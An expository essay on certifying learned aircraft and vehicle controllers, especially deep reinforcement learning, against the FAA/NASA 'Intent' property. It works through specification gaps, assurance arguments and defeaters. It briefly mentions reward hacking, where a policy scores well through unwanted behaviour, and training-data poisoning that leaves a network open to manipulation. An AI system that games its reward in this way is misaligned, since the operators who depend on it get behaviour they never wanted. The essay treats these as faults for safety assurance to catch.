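# Evidence that the specified behaviour of a learned controller is correct and complete

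## The claim of intent and what a learned controller changes

Deep reinforcement learning produces a control system by trial and error. Engineers write a formula that scores behaviour, rather than the rule that turns sensor readings into commands, and a training program adjusts a neural network until it scores well. Researchers have proposed such controllers for aircraft, cars, robots and home energy systems. Where a mistake can injure someone, an authority has to approve the controller first, and approval rests on a written specification of what the controller must do. Tests can help show that the controller obeys the specification, but a controller can pass every test even if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Aviation researchers at NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use the term Intent for the property of a specification being correct and complete.

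### The three Overarching Properties

Intent is one of three "Overarching Properties". According to *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), knowing that a product has all three is enough for an authority to approve it for installation on an aircraft.

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the built system obeys its defined intended behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
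- Innocuity: any part of the system that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is the needs and constraints that the stakeholders express, and it always includes those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations. Stakeholders are all the people with an interest in what the product does and the authority to influence its design. The defined intended behaviour is the record of the desired behaviour, typically a set of written requirements. Holloway describes the desired behaviour as a shared understanding in people's heads and the defined intended behaviour as its physical representation, so Intent is a claim that the record matches the understanding. Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known external and internal conditions, normal and abnormal, in which the system is used. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises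 the safety assessment. Innocuity is included partly because engineers reuse components, which may contain functions that the new product doesn't need.

The properties come from a workshop that the FAA held in December 2015 for invited participants from industry and government. (Daw and Holloway (2025), in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the year as 2005, but Holloway's memorandum has 2015, and both documents date the follow-up meetings to April and July 2016.) The participants wanted to reduce the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a small general set. They presented the result in public in September 2016, which drew both anger and enthusiasm, and a working group settled the present wording in April 2019. The properties remain a proposal, but Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based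 Runway Alignment System*, write that the FAA and NASA are considering them as a foundation for an alternative way to approve software that existing standards cannot handle. Nobody has demonstrated that the three properties are sufficient. Holloway's evidence is that doubters had a standing challenge from 2016 to describe a product that has all three and still ought to fail, and none had done so by 2019.

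Most engineers would call the defined intended behaviour "the requirements", and would call checking it against stakeholders' wishes "validation". The working group avoided both words, as well as "verification", because their meanings differ and sometimes conflict across industries, and people tend to skip the definition of a term they think they already know. An unfamiliar phrase such as "defined intended behaviour" at least prompts readers to look at the definition. Holloway adds that the three labels have no meaning of their own. Six years later, Daw and Holloway judged that avoiding the familiar terms had only partly worked. The word "requirement" is hard to avoid, and below it means one statement in the record of the desired behaviour.

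A product can have either Intent or Correctness without the other. An example from Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019), can illustrate both cases. Pilots use engine thrust reversers to slow an aircraft after touchdown, and the reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. Suppose the engineers record "on the ground" as "the weight switches on both main wheels give a signal", and the software follows that rule exactly. The software has Correctness, but if a switch is damaged, or a crosswind forces a banked landing with weight on one side only, it will report an aircraft on the runway as airborne. The product lacks Intent because the record left out conditions that the stakeholders cared about. If the engineers instead record a rule that handles damaged switches, crosswinds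 and wet runways on which wheels slide without turning, but a programmer makes the code read only the left-hand switch, the product has Intent and lacks Correctness. Tests against the record would catch the programmer's error, but software that follows the two-switch rule would always pass them.

The required strength of the evidence for Intent depends on the design assurance level (DAL), an aviation grade from A to E. The safety assessment sets the level according to the worst effect of a failure, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) matches the five levels to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Paul and colleagues put their runway-alignment system at level A because wrong steering during landing could be catastrophic. The level also depends on the kind of aircraft. For a small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA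 considers that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control. Holloway's text applies the DAL to Intent by requiring the means of showing that the record is correct and complete to be "commensurate with" the level, but it does not specify what evidence would be commensurate with level A or any other level.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop that runs in time steps. At each step the controller receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The action changes the situation, and the controller receives a new state together with a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

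r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, gives a translation for control engineers: the policy is what they call the controller, the environment is the plant, the action is the manipulated variable, and the reward takes the place of the error or cost function.

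The learning is "deep" when the policy is a neural network with many layers, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. A control system with such a policy is a DRL controller. To find which actions work well, the training program has to try some that turn out badly, which would be dangerous in a real aircraft with people on board. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and the action. The simulator also determines which situations the policy encounters in training, and its inaccuracies can end up in the policy. After training, engineers can freeze the policy or let it keep learning in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen and which an authority can assess before use, from "learning" ones, which it treats as a research problem. The controllers discussed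 here are frozen.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS-RL, its method of building safety arguments, with a small example, a learned controller for a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has two driven wheels and has to carry goods to a destination. The area contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which stand for anything that might harm the goods, such as radiation or magnetism. The vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle are placed at random. The vehicle has three sets of 16 range sensors, one set each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle, so its state is a list of 48 numbers. Its action is a pair of wheel speeds. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

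The developers train the policy with an algorithm that uses two networks, one to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring and one to choose the action. The reward function gives the vehicle a reward for getting closer to the destination. It is also designed to subtract 0.1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

### Four things that can disagree

With ordinary software an assessor compares what people want, what they wrote down, and what the engineers built. Reinforcement learning adds the reward function and the environment in which the policy trains. For the delivery vehicle the parts are these:

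| What can disagree | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | Goods arrive undamaged, and nobody is put at risk in fetching a damaged vehicle |
| Written requirements (the defined intended behaviour) | Three safety requirements, SR1 to SR3 |
| Reward function and training environment | Pay for progress, penalties for zones and collisions, and a simulator that places objects at random |
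| Trained policy | A network that turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds |

Intent relates the desired behaviour to the written requirements. Correctness relates the written requirements to the finished system, which here means the trained policy running in the vehicle. Neither definition includes the reward function, so a policy trained with a poor reward function could still have Correctness if it satisfies the requirements.

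The reward function still matters to an assessor of Intent, because it plays the role that detailed design requirements play in ordinary software. In conventional aircraft development, engineers derive system requirements from aircraft requirements, then requirements for each item of software or hardware, and they justify each level against the one above. For example, they turn "on the ground" into a rule about weight switches and wheel speeds, and then turn the rule into code. At each level, a reviewer can ask whether the meaning has been preserved. The FAA writes that these links break when the item is a learned network. The designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the network, and the lowest-level requirements are in effect the learned algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements.

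Ashmore locates the lost detail in the training data, which encode the wanted function. That fits supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Paul and colleagues deal only with supervised learning, so their argument for Intent includes conditions on the training data. A DRL controller has no labelled examples. Instead, a reward function scores its behaviour in the situations the simulator generates, so the natural counterpart is to examine the reward function and those situations.

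The reward function for the delivery vehicle penalises one collision as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. No requirement sets this ratio, and Imrie and colleagues do not report that a stakeholder agreed to it. Training cannot run without some such ratio, so the reward function settles what the written requirements leave open. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that machine-learning systems are often underspecified because their behaviour comes from data.

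Reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by behaving in a way that nobody wanted, can also expose a fault in the requirements. Imrie and colleagues point out that when this happens, developers may discover that the safety requirements lacked the detail needed to build a suitable reward function. Changing only the reward function would then leave the fault in the requirements uncorrected.

One could compare the reward function directly with what stakeholders want, without using the record. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for this, which measures how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a stakeholder's own preferences among patterns of behaviour. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the preferences people state are not what they really believe. Intent has the same weakness, because it assumes that stakeholders have the knowledge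 to express the desired behaviour. Holloway lists this as an assumption that an applicant must state but need not justify. Inferring competence from adherence to guidelines has worked well in aviation, and Holloway notes that the working group could turn the assumption into a constraint if future events went against it. The assumption seems weaker for a learned controller than for a familiar component. Imrie and colleagues observe that stakeholders usually do not know how states and actions relate, and that working this out is the task they give to the learning program. A need that nobody has stated does not count against Intent unless the safety assessment or a regulation introduces it.

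### Gaps in the delivery vehicle's requirements

A specification gap is a need or constraint that is missing from the record, or recorded wrongly or ambiguously. The delivery vehicle's specification has gaps of each kind, which are easy to see because Imrie and colleagues print the hazard findings next to the requirements derived from them.

There are three findings. From knowledge of the domain, the mission needs a success rate of at least 60% on the available energy. A hazard and operability study, a structured review of how operation might deviate from plan, found that a cumulative total of around 20 or more time steps inside unsafe zones can put the goods at substantial risk. And although people can recover a vehicle that has broken down, recovering a damaged one endangers the operators who go to fetch it. The requirements that follow are:

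- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left in at least 60% of cases.
- SR2: it "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps".
- SR3: it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

SR1 matches its finding, but SR2 omits the word "cumulatively", so on its plain reading it limits the length of a single stay. A vehicle that spends 10 steps in each of three zones passes, although its total of 30 steps in danger exceeds the study's threshold of 20. Someone who knows the history might read SR2 as a limit on the total, but even then it allows a total of exactly 20 steps, which the finding counts as risky. SR2 is therefore a wrong requirement, meaning one that covers the need but permits something the stakeholders want to prevent or forbids something they want.

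SR3 is ambiguous, meaning that its wording has more than one reasonable reading and not all of them match the need. It can mean that the vehicle may collide on at most 10% of missions. Read literally, it can equally mean that the vehicle avoids a collision with probability 0.1, which allows a collision on 90% of missions. Imrie and colleagues plainly intend the first reading, since the formula they give to their checking software sets an upper limit of 0.1. An engineer who had only the sentence would have to guess, and would probably guess right because the second reading is absurd. When both readings of a requirement are plausible, the engineer has no such clue.

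SR3 covers only collisions with the one obstacle, but the finding concerns operators who retrieve a damaged vehicle, whatever damaged it. A vehicle that tips over, burns out a motor or is damaged in an unsafe zone presents the same danger to operators, and no requirement addresses it. This is a missing requirement, a need that nothing in the record covers. Missing requirements make the record incomplete, whereas wrong and ambiguous ones make it incorrect. They are also the hardest kind of fault to notice, because there is no sentence to check.

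These slips come from a teaching example, so they don't show how often real specifications go wrong. AMLAS-RL assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the wider safety case. Engineers would normally translate the requirements into terms suited to the learned component at the next stage, but Imrie and colleagues judged that SR1 to SR3 needed no translation because the controller has complete control of the vehicle. The wording therefore went to the developers and testers with the slips still in it.

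The testers then had to interpret SR2. They reported an average of 15.94 steps per mission in unsafe zones over the developers' 1,000 trials, and accepted it as satisfying the requirement. Counting time per mission partly restores the meaning of the lost word "cumulatively", but averaging can hide missions that exceed the threshold. The average would be about the same if four missions in five spent 10 steps in the zones and the fifth spent about 40, twice the threshold. SR2 is therefore ambiguous as well as wrong, because it doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each mission or to the average.

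Other requirements may also be missing. In the same results, about 60% of the developers' trials ended at the destination and about 8% in a collision. In the remaining 32% or so, the vehicle ran out of energy on the way, and the requirements do not restrict where it may stop, even inside an unsafe zone. SR1 to SR3 also permit a policy that always drives in reverse, which Imrie and colleagues note could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. An outsider can identify such cases but cannot determine whether they are gaps, because that depends on what the people who run the deliveries and fetch the stranded vehicles need.

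## Assurance arguments written for learned components

No single test can show that a specification has no such gaps, so an applicant has to argue that it has none. An assurance argument is a structured text that begins with a claim, such as "this component has Intent", and sets out the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each. A team led by GE Research wrote such arguments for neural networks under an FAA contract, first for a battery monitor and later for a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown.

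### How a premise-based argument works

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) lays out each argument under three headings. "Believing" contains the claim, "Is justified by applying" contains the reasoning that links the claim to its support, and "To these premises" lists the statements that need evidence before the conclusion holds. The layout follows Holloway's Friendly Argument Notation, which uses plain sentences where other notations use diagrams.

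The team calls an argument valid when evidence shows that every premise is true. Logicians instead call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. An assessor needs to check both that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows from them. Evidence for every premise does little to show that a component has Intent if all the premises could be true of a component that lacks it.

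### Four premises for Intent

The component in the argument is a neural network together with an input conditioner, which stops off-nominal values (those outside the range that the network is meant to handle) from reaching it. A set of high-level requirements serves as its defined intended behaviour. Four premises support the claim that the component has Intent:

- A1: the requirements correctly address all the stakeholder constraints that the desired behaviour depends on.
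- A2: there is a way to verify that the component satisfies the requirements.
- A3: the data used to develop the network contain no malicious inputs.
- A4: the component deals correctly with off-nominal inputs.

Paul and colleagues added the premise about malicious data because good test results do not guarantee a safe network. Someone can corrupt training samples so that the network becomes open to manipulation in service, and tests on clean data may not reveal this vulnerability. They added the premise about off-nominal inputs because training data are often sparse, and networks tend to make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data.

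Only A1 concerns Intent as Holloway defines it. Verifiability is a separate property, because a requirement can be exactly what the stakeholders want and still be impossible to test. Clean data and a good input conditioner are separate too, because a system could have both even if its requirements left out half of what the stakeholders need. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on A1, which nearly repeats the claim. It does not break its most important part into smaller claims that are easier to check, which is how an argument normally helps an assessor.

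The team made the premises deliberately generic and expects engineers to adapt them to each system. In their later report on runway alignment, Paul and colleagues add that engineers may need to split a premise into system-specific sub-premises. This seems essential for A1. An applicant could, for example, argue separately that the list of stakeholders is complete, that each has reviewed the constraints, and that every hazard in the safety assessment has a matching requirement.

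### The battery monitor

The team first applied the argument to a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for several minutes after normal power fails. Two neural networks estimate the condition of its battery. One estimates State of Charge, the share of the stored energy that remains during the current discharge, and the other estimates State of Health, the battery's present capacity as a percentage of its capacity when new. These estimates are meant to save money by avoiding unnecessary maintenance. The hazard assessment found only minor failure conditions, such as the loss of backup power, so the system is at level D.

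Paul and colleagues wrote out the Intent argument for the State of Charge network and dropped A3. Their reason was an analogy with conventional software. Developers of level D software usually do not have to review the quality of its low-level requirements, and the team regards a network's development data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements. For the other premises they proposed human review:

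| Premise | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| A1, stakeholder constraints | A reviewer confirms that the requirements address all the listed constraints |
| A2, verifiability | A reviewer examines the plan for qualifying the power supply |
| A4, off-nominal inputs | A reviewer confirms from the requirements and design documents that a mechanism for such inputs exists |

The team modelled these reviews on objectives in DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software. The reviews are proposals, and the argument diagrams use red for goals for which the team had not generated evidence. The proposed review for A4 is weaker than the premise, because a mechanism can exist and still do the wrong thing.

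The proposed review for A1 would compare the requirements with a written list of constraints, not with what the stakeholders want. The team took its stakeholder expectations from four published standards and guidance documents, plus the business aim of replacing batteries less often. A reviewer can find a listed constraint that has no requirement, but would miss a need absent from both the list and the requirements unless they thought of it themselves. The evidence therefore depends heavily on how well reviewers perform.

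The project did find gaps in the specification by other routes. While developing the networks, the team realised that some properties of the data affected whether the monitor would meet its requirements, and added requirements on the data. A network's output would be a guess wherever the training data had holes or did not cover the operating range. The team found more gaps through the Innocuity argument, which requires a safety assessment to identify every failure mode of the component and the requirements to mitigate each one. Working through those failure modes led the team to add protections so that no decision rests on a network whose inputs lie outside the bounds of its training data. In this case, the failure analysis did more to repair the specification than the reviews proposed for Intent, which nobody had yet carried out.

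### Two accounts of the same monitor

Daw and Holloway's result for the battery monitor seems to conflict with this. They write that the work established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of limits on how representative the data were. The 2023 report, by contrast, states in general terms that the team demonstrates that the power supply has the properties, although its diagrams still mark goals that lack evidence.

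Daw and Holloway refer to the State of Health network, whereas the 2023 report works through the argument for State of Charge. They also cite the GE team's later report on the project's second phase and its 2024 paper for the Digital Avionics Systems Conference. (They date the second-phase report to February 2023, which must be a mistake, because the first-phase report appeared in September of that year.) The 2023 report gives the design of the argument but not all the evidence that its general statement would need. The GE team tried to supply the missing evidence in the later work.

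The shortfall is unsurprising given the data described in 2023, which came from NASA laboratory tests on four lithium-ion batteries. The team trained the State of Health network on three of them and tested it on the fourth. The tests stopped when a battery had lost 30% of its rated capacity, falling from 2 to 1.4 ampere-hours. One requirement is that the monitor must call for maintenance when State of Health is below 70%, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The data therefore end at about the point where the requirement begins to apply, so the network had few if any examples of the batteries it most needs to recognise.

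It is harder to see how the work could establish Innocuity without Correctness. In the 2023 version, Innocuity follows only if the component satisfies its requirements, because the requirements mitigate the failure modes. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the approach an ad hoc solution, which they adopted because nobody can identify the "parts" of a neural network that the requirements do not call for. Either the later work changed the argument, or "established" means only that the premises specific to Innocuity were supported. In the second case, an assessor could not treat the result as independent reassurance about a component whose Correctness is in doubt.

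The battery monitor case also bears on a dispute about whether the Overarching Properties are usable. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes them as too abstract to be an actionable and complete means of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, and they list case studies to show that real projects use the properties successfully. The battery monitor supports a narrower conclusion about learned components. The argument helped engineers find out what they could not show, which is useful to know before approval, but it did not enable them to demonstrate Intent.

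### A runway-alignment system at level A

The 2026 report covers a much more dangerous function. An aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each camera feeds a separate perception subsystem that contains an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other no human supervises it.

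Like the 2023 version, the revised Intent argument calls for requirements that are correct, complete and verifiable. It now also requires that the development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples, and that nobody use the network outside the scope of the desired behaviour. Paul and colleagues put conditions on data under Intent because they follow the FAA in treating the learned algorithm as the counterpart of low-level requirements. This may explain why unrepresentative data counted against Intent as well as Correctness in the later battery work.

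The safety assessment lists failure conditions at three levels. The system-level conditions are loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering. The conditions for the perception subsystems are loss of the correction data and misleading correction data. The conditions for the network are a robustness failure, in which slight distortions of an image produce a wrong answer, and inputs that differ from the training data, for example after a sensor update. The team counts any network behaviour that can contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if an occasional error is normal for a network. The list is illustrative, and according to a footnote it is hard to prove that an assessment of such a system has found every failure condition.

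Two of the resulting requirements show how a hazard can lead to an addition to the record. To counter robustness failures, the team requires training data to include artificial variations of the images, covering all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions. This is a derived requirement, which engineers cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement. It governs the data because nobody can write a meaningful requirement for an individual weight in the network. The word "known" limits it to variations that somebody has already thought of.

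The second addition applies to a different component, the flight management system, which must announce a failure when the correction values from all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. The team added this requirement because a network can give a wrong answer to a normal image, and nothing inside the perception subsystem can detect the error. The team also changed the Innocuity argument so that requirements on downstream components can mitigate a network's failures, which means the record for the network covers only part of the protection.

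The printed requirements also have gaps. The system-level and high-level requirements cover the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but they don't specify how accurate it has to be, and they omit the distance from the centre line, which the networks are also supposed to estimate. Daw and Holloway hold that the performance expected on unseen inputs belongs in the requirements, as part of Intent. The network's squared error on night images was four to six times its error on morning, afternoon or overcast images, and without a stated tolerance an assessor cannot tell whether the night result is acceptable. The requirements are examples in a research project, and the team puts the quality of the training-data requirement outside its scope. But the stated purpose of the argument is to ensure that requirements are correct and complete, and a reader who applied its first premise to these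 examples would have to reject them.

Paul and colleagues end with five questions for future research:

- How can engineers define "off-nominal" when inputs are as complex as images?
- How can they quantify the probability that a network fails, as they do for ordinary sensors?
- Can the arguments take account of how explainable a network is?
- How can anyone test efficiently whether a data set represents complicated operating conditions?
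- What reliable methods can detect a network's failures during operation?

All five concern the network, its data or its operation. None addresses how to establish that the requirements match what stakeholders want, although the team proposes to look for logical gaps in the premises by applying them to more systems.

### From data sets to simulators and rewards

The GE arguments cover only networks trained by supervised learning, though the team thinks they could be modified for other techniques. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft aviation standard with a similar limit. Its first issue covers only non-adaptive supervised learning, and only up to level C.

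Sherifi adapts the Intent argument to a DRL controller in a single diagram, drawing on the 2023 report, and describes it in one sentence as the process of showing that the control system's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Holloway's definition instead requires the record of the intended behaviour to match the desired behaviour. The difference is important for a learned controller because it still acts in situations the record does not cover. Sherifi does not explain what evidence would show that a reward function or a simulator reflects stakeholders' wishes, and does not apply the argument to an actual controller.

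The four premises could be rewritten for a DRL controller as follows. The adapted wording does not come from the GE team or Sherifi.

| Premise | For a supervised network | Adapted for a DRL controller |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The requirements address all stakeholder constraints | They also settle how to trade one need against another wherever the reward function needs a ratio |
| A2 | Engineers can verify the requirements | Engineers can check each requirement on complete runs, and it is clear whether a limit applies to every run or to an average |
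| A3 | The development data contain no malicious inputs | The simulator represents the foreseeable operating conditions accurately enough, and neither it nor the reward function makes unwanted behaviour pay |
| A4 | The component deals with off-nominal inputs | The system also detects unfamiliar situations that the controller's own actions have brought about, and responds safely |

A4 changes because a controller's action helps determine the next state, so a series of small errors can lead to states that training never covered. A filter that examines one state at a time may also miss a harmful sequence in which each state is normal. For example, if the delivery vehicle spent ten time steps in each of three unsafe zones, every step would look normal.

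A3 changes the most. With supervised learning, the team was worried about bad samples. A simulator can generate millions of situations, none of them malicious, and still leave out crosswinds, and a reward function can encourage the wrong behaviour even if nobody has tampered with it. Paul and colleagues recognise the general problem that the quantity a network learns to optimise is only a proxy for the true intent and can differ from it, but none of their four premises deals with this problem.

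A3 is relevant to Intent because, in practice, examining the reward function is one way to find out what the requirements left open. An engineer could object that how the policy learned does not matter if the requirements are complete and the finished policy satisfies them. That follows from the definition, but it assumes the requirements are complete, which the argument is supposed to prove. Dropping A3 at level D, as the team did for the battery monitor, would therefore have larger consequences for a DRL controller. Nobody would have to review the reward function of a level D controller, which could be flying a small uncrewed aircraft.

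Some of the evidence for the adapted premises exists in outline. Sherifi lists four checks from a position paper by aerospace engineers. Two test whether the controller satisfies predefined properties, one while it explores during training and the other when it uses the learned policy. Another tests whether the model used for verification represents the real environment accurately enough, which would support the part of A3 about the simulator. The last compares the total reward in the target environment with the total in training and requires the difference to stay within a set margin. This comparison can reveal a misleading simulator but not a faulty reward function, because the same function produces both totals. A controller that earns the reward in an unwanted way would pass if it did so equally well in both environments.

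### What AMLAS-RL assumes at the start

AMLAS-RL, the method that Imrie and colleagues illustrate with the delivery vehicle, deals directly with reinforcement learning. Its first stage takes the safety requirements that the wider safety process has allocated to the learned component. Developers then restate them where necessary in terms suited to that component, design the reward function and training environment, and train the policy. Testers check the trained policy against the requirements, using trials and software that evaluates requirements as formulas.

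The vehicle's results are stronger evidence for Correctness on collisions than on success. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on the 8% collision rate is a little under two percentage points, so the policy probably meets the 10% limit in the simulator. The margin on the 60% success rate is about three points, so the true rate could be above or below the required minimum.

More trials would narrow these margins but would not strengthen the case for Intent. AMLAS-RL takes the allocated safety requirements as correct, so it leaves open most of what A1 is meant to establish. The two kinds of argument could be combined, with an Intent argument supplying the requirements and AMLAS-RL showing that the policy satisfies them. Findings from developing the policy would also have to feed back into the Intent argument. When developers cannot write a sensible reward function from a requirement, or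 when the policy exploits the one they wrote, they have learned something about the requirement, and somebody has to reopen the case for A1.

### Can stakeholders say what they want?

Every version of the argument rests on Holloway's assumption, which applicants need not justify, that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behaviour.

There is a good case for such a rule. An applicant who had to prove that no stakeholder had an unexpressed need would never finish. The rule also lets an assessor check Intent, since it limits the comparison to needs that somebody has expressed. The safety assessment and the regulations provide a safeguard for needs that no stakeholder expresses. The assumption is also plausible for a familiar product. The battery team could take most of its expectations from published documents because other people had already worked out what a recorder's backup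 supply should do.

The assumption that stakeholders know what to ask for is hardest to defend for the technologies that the Overarching Properties are meant to serve. Daw and Holloway explain that the properties are for complex or emerging systems, where people do not yet broadly agree on what the safety objectives should be, so applicants must propose and justify the objectives themselves. Relying on safety assessment as a backstop also has a weakness, because a second assumption in Holloway's text places that assessment outside the properties. The assessment has to exist and address the whole product, but an Intent argument does not have to show that the assessment found every hazard.

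The GE projects also suggest that people learn what they need as the work proceeds. The battery team recognised the requirements on data only while developing the networks. For runway alignment, Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and regulators, among others, to specify, audit and agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, probably because no single group already has the knowledge to do so.

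For a DRL controller, treating the assumption as a fifth premise with its own evidence would be safer. An applicant could record whom the developers consulted, what examples of the controller's behaviour those people saw, and whether they changed their requests afterwards. The assumption would be doubtful if the requests were still changing at the last review, but an end to the changes would modestly support it, as long as the examples had included unusual situations.

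### Looking for reasons to doubt

An assurance argument that lists only supporting evidence can look stronger than it is, so reviewers also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a premise or step in the argument. The applicant has to answer each defeater by producing evidence against it, changing the design or the requirements, or making a more modest claim. The authority can see any defeaters that remain unanswered.

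The flight management requirement in the runway system shows how this works. The premise under attack is that the requirement mitigates wrong answers from the networks. A reviewer could raise at least four doubts:

- The networks may share a weakness, such as poor performance at night, and agree on the same wrong answer.
- Two networks may agree on a wrong value while the third is right, so that "all three" do not disagree.
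- The requirement gives no tolerance for disagreement and no length for a cycle. If a cycle took one second, the aircraft would roll for 10 seconds before any announcement.
- The version without a human supervisor has nobody to act on an announcement, and the requirement does not specify what the system should do next.

Resolving the first doubt requires evidence about how often the networks fail together. The others can be resolved by changing the text. Specifying a tolerance and a cycle time would remove an ambiguity, adding a rule for when two networks disagree with the third would correct a requirement that is wrong as it stands, and requiring an action after the announcement would fill a gap. Paul and colleagues do present the three-way redundancy as a simple example and note that there are other solutions. A reader can find these doubts without special data or software by trying to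 imagine the premise failing.

Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, built arguments for three publicly available aviation applications and used defeaters to assess the doubt in those arguments. The applications are a vision system that guides an aircraft to a runway, a collision-avoidance network, and an engine condition monitor. Späth and colleagues found some common ground among the arguments, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway, who co-wrote that study, explain that the runway argument concentrates on the quality of the training data, measures of performance, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, while the engine argument has to link the behaviour of a physics-informed model to the safety goals of the whole system.

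The collision-avoidance case is the most instructive for DRL controllers. Its network imitates a logic table that experts had already validated, so the table separately records what the network should do in each situation. An assessor can check most doubts about Intent against the table, and the applicant can use mathematical proof and runtime safeguards to deal with differences between the table and the network. Developers usually use reinforcement learning because they have no such table, so an assessor who is unsure what a DRL controller should do has to consult the written requirements or the stakeholders.

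Daw and Holloway also describe applying the properties to ADIMA, an automated peripheral detection system that uses a neural network. The exercise showed that it was hard to specify the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is supposed to work) and to decide how much verification would be enough. Other approaches had left both implicit. An unclear operating domain damages an Intent argument early, because nobody can judge whether requirements are complete without knowing which situations they have to cover.

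A defeater can be listed only if a reviewer thinks of it. A list with every item answered shows that the argument survived the doubts people raised, and its value depends on who raised them and how hard they tried. This is one reason to be careful with automation. Paul and colleagues plan software that would assemble diagrams of the argument from a database of requirements and evidence. Daw and Holloway warn that automation is premature while the acceptable means of compliance are still unclear, because applicants and authorities must first learn what counts as sufficient reasoning, and because writing arguments by hand gives reviewers a chance to find weaknesses.

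### Relying less on the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principles of classical assurance for computer systems that pose significant risks. These principles require a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose reducing the trust placed in learned components by guarding them with simpler ones, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, that keep the system safe when the learned components fail. They contrast this with attempts to make the learned component itself trustworthy, an approach closer to that of the GE arguments. They also accept that many systems need both approaches. For example, a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to perceive other vehicles.

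Sherifi proposes this kind of guard for DRL controllers in aircraft. Monitors track the controller's inputs, outputs and internal state, and a switch transfers control to a conventional backup when the monitors detect a problem. The flight management requirement in the runway system is a weaker guard, since it only calls for comparing three learned estimates and announcing a failure.

A guard narrows the question of Intent. Engineers can write its requirements in conventional terms, such as a minimum distance or a maximum bank angle, and trace each one to a hazard and to a piece of code. An authority could then demand the strongest evidence for this short list and accept less for the learned controller's full specification. The list must still be correct and complete. A guard enforces only recorded limits, so a hazard missing from the safety assessment will probably be missing from the guard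 too. The record must also cover the new needs the guard creates, including when the switch may act and whether the backup can recover from the state in which it takes over.

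## What logical analysis can show about a set of requirements

Engineers may write a few limits for a guard or a full specification for a learned controller. In either case, an assessor has to ask whether meeting these requirements would give the stakeholders what they want. Part of the answer is a matter of logic, which a computer can work out once the requirements are precise enough.

### The entailment

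Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the basic relationship in a 1997 article, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They distinguish three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. A domain assumption describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour that engineers can build directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as

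E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about the world, the engineer has to add it to E, where other people can check it.

"Specification" here covers only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, such as a sensor reading or a motor command. Engineers usually use the word for the whole record, including R.

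Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The machine can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops, so a machine that switches off the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car rise 12 inches instead, the machine still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of almost 4 inches. E is then false, so the proof no longer applies to the real lift.

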